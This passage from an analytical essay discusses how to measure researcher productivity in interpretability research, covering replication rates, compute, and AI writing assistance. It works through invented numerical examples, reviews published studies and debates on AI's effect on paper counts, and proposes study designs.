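Suppose that in an invented field, 20 researchers produce 40 results in an early year and 100 researchers produce 180 in a later one. Output per researcher falls from 2 to 1.8. Independent replications confirmed 4 of the 5 early results tested (80 per cent) and 42 of the 60 later ones tested (70 per cent). Multiplied by these shares, output per researcher falls from 1.6 to 1.26, or by 21 per cent.

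Five replications are too few to estimate reliably how many of the 40 results would replicate. Even if researchers had picked the five at random, four successes would be consistent with a true replication rate anywhere from 28 to 99 per cent. The table keeps the later year at 1.26 and varies only the early share.

| Share of early results that survive | Early adjusted output per researcher | Change by the later year |
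|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.60 | up 110% |
| 50% | 1.00 | up 26% |
| 63% | 1.26 | unchanged |
| 80% | 1.60 | down 21% |
| 100% | 2.00 | down 37% |

The field's output per researcher could have more than doubled or fallen by over a third. The 60 later replications greatly reduce this uncertainty, placing the later figure between about 1.0 and 1.5.

Counting only results that somebody has confirmed is worse. The early researchers would have 4 confirmed results, or 0.2 each, and the later ones 42, or 0.42 each. Output per researcher would appear to double, mainly because people checked a third of the later results and only an eighth of the early ones.

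People tend to check results that are famous or that they already doubt, and recent results have had less time to be checked, so replicated results are not a random sample. Results can also fail together. If 45 of the 180 later results depended on one method and that method proved unsound, the survival share could drop by as much as 25 percentage points at once.

Time spent on replication also needs to be counted consistently. If ten of the 100 later researchers only checked other people's work, the other 90 produced two new results each, the same as the early researchers. The ten should be excluded when measuring how productive discoverers are, but included when a funder wants to know what the whole field delivers. The survival share could not be calculated without their work.

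None of these studies gives a replication rate by year, and nobody appears to have published one for mechanistic interpretability. The human repositories that Bai and colleagues checked cannot be used to calculate one, because one repository dates from 2022, four from 2024, five from 2025, and none from 2020, 2021 or 2023.

Checking a random sample of papers from each year would be a reasonable start. Human experts needed an average of 3.35 hours to check each human-written repository in that study. At that speed, checking 30 papers from each of the six years from 2020 to 2025 would take about 600 hours, less than a third of one person's working year. With only thirty papers per year, a share near 70 per cent would have a margin of error of about plus or minus 16 percentage points. The checks would mostly test reproduction, since replicating a finding in a new model takes longer. Old code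 may also fail because the libraries it needs have changed, so reviewers would have to distinguish code that didn't run from code that ran but gave a different answer.

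## Separating researchers' productivity from compute and AI assistance

Even if every published result survived checking, output per researcher could rise for reasons unrelated to the size of the field. Interpretability researchers had better hardware and larger models in 2025 than in 2020, as well as AI systems that could write some of their code and text.

### Adding compute to the equation

In the Jones law, compute is part of θ, along with every other outside influence. A simpler equation gives it a term of its own:

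ln Y = a + α ln L + γ ln C

- Y is the field's output in a year.
- L is the number of researchers.
- C is the compute they use, for instance hours of processor time adjusted for the speed of the processor.
- a covers everything else, including earlier results, software and AI assistance.
- α (alpha) is the elasticity of output with respect to researchers when compute and everything in a stay the same.
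- γ (gamma) is the corresponding elasticity for compute.

*Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) applies an equation of this form to AI research as a whole, with compute as the capital and AI researchers as the labour. Its two exponents must sum to 1, so α cannot exceed 1 unless extra compute reduces output. This restriction rules out increasing returns in advance, so an analyst testing for them has to drop it.

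In an invented field, the number of researchers doubles every year and their compute quadruples.

| Year | Researchers | Compute | Output | Output per researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 20 | 4 | 28 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 40 | 16 | 80 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 80 | 64 | 226 | 2.8 |

Output grows 2.83-fold a year, which is one and a half doublings. Researchers double once a year and compute doubles twice, so any values with α + 2γ = 1.5 fit the table perfectly. They have very different implications for a funder who doubles the number of researchers without buying more compute:

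| α | γ | Change in output per researcher |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | down 29% |
| 1.0 | 0.25 | unchanged |
| 1.5 | 0 | up 41% |

An analyst who leaves compute out is in effect assuming the last row. The estimated elasticity is then α + γ × (growth of compute ÷ growth of researchers), with growth measured in logarithms. If the first row is correct, the estimate is 0.5 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5, and a crowded field appears to have strongly increasing returns. A funder who doubled the number of researchers without adding compute would expect 183 per cent more output and get 41 per cent.

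The equation also assumes that compute can replace researchers to a fixed degree. Besiroglu and colleagues assumed the same, and noted that investing more in scientists may be better if they are harder to replace than this. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labour at AI companies, where 0 means that adding one is no use without adding the other. The estimate is 2.58 when compute is measured as a total, so the two replace each other easily. It is −0.10, or roughly zero, when compute is measured as the number of experiments near the size of the leading models.

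Interpretability includes both kinds of work. An hour of processor time is enough for many experiments on GPT-2 small but hardly any on a model thousands of times larger, so γ could be close to zero for one researcher and large for another.

### What researchers could run in 2020 and in 2025

The evidence on compute comes mostly from neighbouring fields. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) examines the GPUs (chips that run neural networks) reported in 13,921 papers at three NLP conferences between 2020 and 2025. Reported GPU capability increased, mainly because authors moved to newer generations of chip and used medium-sized groups of them. But many papers did not report their GPUs, and reporting became more common over the period, which may account for part of any trend. Differences in hardware explained little of the difference in citations between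 papers.

Typical projects use a modest amount of compute. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) gives a median of four GPUs per accepted paper, though a few very large projects raise the mean to 46. One interpretability project, *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), used about 192 GPU-hours on H100s and 62 on older A100s through a commercial provider. One of its main training runs occupied four H100s for about four hours, so the H100 total equals about twelve such runs.

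The models available for study changed much more. The largest version of GPT-2, from 2019, has 1.5 billion weights, and the largest Llama 3.1, which anyone could download from 2024, has 405 billion. But according to Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, a lab with high-end GPUs can study models of up to about 70 billion weights, while a model of 530 billion needs about a terabyte of GPU memory, spread over several machines, just to load.

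Models therefore grew faster than interpretability researchers' ability to study them. In 2019 and 2020, the median open model released was 2.7 times as large as the median model in the interpretability papers that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues surveyed. By 2024, it was 10.3 times as large. This widening gap does not mean that researchers had less compute than before.

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which has funding from the US National Science Foundation, is an attempt to close the gap. It keeps large models loaded on shared servers that it runs, and NNsight users send their experiments there. Users take turns on the same copy of a model, so nobody has to load their own. In tests on models with up to 66 billion weights, the service was faster than a local machine for those with 3 billion or more. Early users also tried it on the 405-billion-weight Llama.

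NDIF makes C harder to measure, because the compute behind an experiment no longer appears in the researcher's own budget. Free artefacts such as Gemma Scope have the same effect, since Google DeepMind paid once to train the SAEs for everyone who used them. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) notes that describing an SAE's features can still mean paying for a commercial model.

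Suppose 200 projects a year each use 500 GPU-hours to train SAEs and 200 for experiments. A company then uses 100,000 GPU-hours to train better SAEs and releases them for free. Researchers now report only the 200 GPU-hours per project for experiments, so they appear to be doing better work with less than a third of the compute. But each project still uses 700 GPU-hours when the company's compute is divided among them.

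These gains did not reach everyone. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) says that experiments on the largest open models were still too expensive for most academic labs. Orgad and colleagues warn that findings from the small models still common in the field may not transfer to realistic settings. But the reliance on small models helps in measuring productivity, because compute was never the main constraint on a large body of that work.

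### AI assistance and five measures of productivity

AI assistance, rather than researchers' own productivity, could explain any rise in output per researcher after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Interpretability researchers were probably early users. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) covers 1,121,912 papers from January 2020 to September 2024 and finds that text modified by language models spread fastest in computer science.

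Whether AI makes researchers more productive depends on the measure. Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research*, review the literature and distinguish five measures that do not move together:

| Measure | What happens with AI use |
|---|---|
| Papers per researcher | Up 23.7 to 89.3%, depending on the field and the author's background |
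| Citations | A larger share goes to AI-assisted work |
| Performance in writing and coding experiments | Clear gains, mostly among less skilled people |
| Novelty and disruption | No comparable gain |
| Breakthroughs | No acceleration to match the number of papers |

The first row comes from a study of 2.1 million preprints. The review also draws on an analysis of 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences by Hao and colleagues, who found that researchers doing AI-augmented work published 3.02 times as many papers as others and received 4.84 times as many citations. The range of topics shrank by 4.63 per cent, and engagement between scientists fell by 22 per cent. The threefold difference in papers may partly reflect a greater tendency among productive researchers to adopt AI. In a survey of 6,215 researchers that the review cites, 70 per cent named legal uncertainty as the main barrier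 to adopting AI.

The evidence is weaker for the last two rows. The works on breakthroughs that Castellacci and colleagues cite date from 2011 and 2020, before ChatGPT, so they show a long-term trend but not how generative AI affected it. The general warning still applies to interpretability, because a count of papers is the measure that AI assistance is most likely to raise, whether or not people understand neural networks any better.

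### A dispute about dates

In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied 2.1 million preprints. They trained a detector to recognise abstracts written with a language model's help, and assumed that an author had adopted language models when the detector first flagged one of their abstracts. Adopters then published 36.2 per cent more on arXiv than similar authors who were never flagged, 52.9 per cent more on the biology server bioRxiv, and 59.8 per cent more on SSRN, which covers social science, law and the humanities.

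Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, showed that this way of dating adoption produces an apparent rise in output even when there is no effect. By definition, the month before an author's first flagged paper contains no flagged papers, and such months tend to have few papers of any kind, so later output looks high by comparison. In their simplest model, a detector that flags 30 per cent of papers at random makes the month before adoption look 30 per cent less productive than usual, so later output appears to rise by 43 per cent. When they replaced the detector with a search for the words "data", "paper" or "find", the apparent gain was just as large.

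In *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026) accepted that the bias was real but argued that it was too small to explain their result. Authors flagged in 2023 published 17 to 25 per cent more in the first half of 2024 than in the first half of 2022. That comparison has no control group, so it includes any general growth in publishing. A more cautious version, whose controls also included authors not yet flagged, gave a gain of about 7 per cent. The same tests found no effect in data from before ChatGPT.

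A modest gain therefore seems likely, and the original estimate of 36 per cent for arXiv is probably too high. Kusumegi and colleagues make no causal claim, and they excluded the core AI subfields, where most interpretability papers would be. The bias at issue in the dispute would also arise if an analyst dated a lab's adoption of TransformerLens from the lab's first paper using the library.

### When paper counts changed

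Contaldi (2026), in *Is the arXiv Apocalypse upon us?*, fitted a trend to monthly arXiv submissions instead of using detectors, and found two dates after the pandemic when the growth rate changed.

The first change in arXiv's growth came in mid-2022, before ChatGPT, and reflected the boom in AI research, although Contaldi could not fully separate it from the recovery after the pandemic. From January 2022 to November 2025, the number of papers listed under computer science grew by 24 per cent a year. The number of all other papers grew by 8.1 per cent a year, close to arXiv's historical rate, so several years of chat assistants had no visible effect on output in other fields. A small effect on individuals is still possible, because if a fifth of authors had published 7 per cent more, total output would have risen by only 1.4 per cent.

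The second break came between December 2025 and February 2026, shortly after companies released models that could carry out long tasks with little supervision. Since then, submissions outside computer science have been 17 per cent above trend. The largest change was in mathematics, where papers rose from 3,945 in September 2025 to 8,203 a year later, and distinct authors rose from 8,267 to 13,536. Papers per author, calculated as in fractional counting, rose from 0.48 to 0.61, or 27 per cent in a year. Li and colleagues found no such rise in computer science in the 15 years to 2025.

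AI agents arrived too late to have much influence on papers published by the end of 2025. Chat assistants could have raised output a little from 2023 onwards, but in computer science their effect is hard to separate from that of the AI boom. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025 and associates faster growth in computer science after 2022 with language models. But it measures total papers, which the boom alone would have increased.

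Contaldi found no break in 2026 in arXiv's category for AI, which grew by 43 per cent that year after growing by 47 per cent a year previously. AI assistance may have had little effect there, or it may have sustained growth that would otherwise have slowed. For Contaldi's own paper, Claude Opus 5.5 retrieved and analysed the data and wrote a first draft in about 3.75 hours under Contaldi's direction. Contaldi estimated that this work would otherwise have taken at least a week, which suggests that the effect on a single project can be large. Anyone who extends an interpretability series into 2026 will need to allow for AI assistance.

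### Four ways to separate the causes

| Design | Data needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Count only studies on small models | Largest model and GPU-hours for each project | The best people and questions may have moved to larger models |
| Follow the same authors over time | Linked author records, with career stage and compute | Those who stay become more senior while everyone's tools improve |
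| Compare output before and after a tool's release, for users and non-users | Monthly output of each group, and a record of who used the tool | Groups choose whether to adopt |
| Compare interpretability with other machine learning topics | Researchers, output and GPUs for each topic | Some topics have more easy work left than others |

Following the same authors over time matters because researchers differ widely in productivity. In *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science*, Bertolotti, Myers and Tham (2025) inferred American professors' productivity from what they would give up for more funding or time. Within narrow fields, a professor at the 90th percentile was about 29 times as productive as one at the 10th, though the researchers treat this figure as a plausible upper bound. With gaps that wide, an influx of newcomers can hold the average down, as it did in computer science.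 Tracking individuals removes this effect but does not hold compute constant.

A tool's release comes closer to an experiment. If labs that adopt a library go from 10 papers to 16 while other labs go from 10 to 13, a before-and-after comparison puts the library's effect at six papers, but subtracting the other labs' growth reduces it to three. To avoid the dating problem, an analyst should use the calendar date of the release and sort labs by something fixed before then, such as whether they studied the kind of model the library supports. The release also has to be well separated from other events, which is a problem for TransformerLens because it dates from August 2022, only three months before ChatGPT.

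Comparing topics can estimate α directly. If two topics had the same growth in compute and AI assistance, those terms cancel when one equation is subtracted from the other:

α = difference in output growth ÷ difference in researcher growth

Suppose, with invented figures, that interpretability's researchers and output both grew eightfold, while another topic's researchers doubled and its output tripled. Taken separately, interpretability has an elasticity of 1 and the other topic 1.58, so neither shows diminishing returns. Comparing growth between the two topics gives an elasticity of ln(8/3) ÷ ln(8/2) = 0.71, which does show diminishing returns.

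The other topics need to have grown less than interpretability. The AI category as a whole is a poor choice because it grew quickly and mixes topics with very different hardware needs. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (Maganur and Kejriwal, 2026) counted 12,520 papers in the category in 2021 and 44,832 in 2025. Output should also be measured by something other than papers, because the number of published authors rises almost automatically with the number of papers, which pushes α towards 1.

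### A concrete test on small models

The small-model design is the most practical of the four, especially with a comparison topic to account for AI assistance. An analyst would compare two periods, such as 2021–22 and 2024–25, with the second ending before December 2025. Projects would qualify if they ran entirely on models small enough for a single ordinary GPU and used no SAEs or other artefacts that took a lot of compute to train. The authors would report their GPU-hours to confirm that compute use had hardly changed between the periods.

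The next step would be to draw a random sample of people who worked on such projects in each period, including students and staff who published nothing. Each person would report how much time they spent, and independent reviewers would check their findings. Output would be the number of findings that pass this check, with credit divided among the people who produced them. The same procedure would cover a machine learning topic that also relies on small models but attracted few new people.

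Sampling people avoids the problem of uncertain headcounts, because the analyst needs to know only that interpretability grew, which no count disputes.

The table shows two possible results, with 300 researcher-years in each group and period.

| | Surviving findings, 2021–22 | Surviving findings, 2024–25 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Result for increasing returns** | | | |
| Interpretability | 150 | 240 | up 60% |
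| Comparison topic | 150 | 165 | up 10% |
| **Result against** | | | |
| Interpretability | 150 | 135 | down 10% |
| Comparison topic | 150 | 165 | up 10% |

In the first case, output per researcher in interpretability rose 45 per cent relative to the comparison topic. If findings occur independently, the 95 per cent interval runs from 8 to 97 per cent, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The evidence that the field's growth caused the gain would be stronger if the gain was concentrated among people who built on the field's own tools and results. In the second case, interpretability fell 18 per cent relative to the comparison topic, with an interval from a loss of 41 per cent to a gain of 13 per cent, which rules out a large benefit from growth but not a small one. If output per researcher had risen by 60 per cent in both topics, there would be no sign that the size of the field was responsible.

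Finding 300 researcher-years for 2021–22 would be difficult because the community around the circuits work was probably too small. The analyst would have to include NLP researchers who studied models' internals. With 100 researcher-years per group, the interval in the first case would run from a 14 per cent loss to a 145 per cent gain, so even a 45 per cent advantage would be weak evidence of a real difference.

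The test would also leave γ unknown for large models, where compute probably matters most. A service like NDIF could help estimate it by allocating scarce time on its largest models by lottery. Apart from their access to compute, winners and losers would then differ only by chance, so the difference in their later output would measure the effect of that access.
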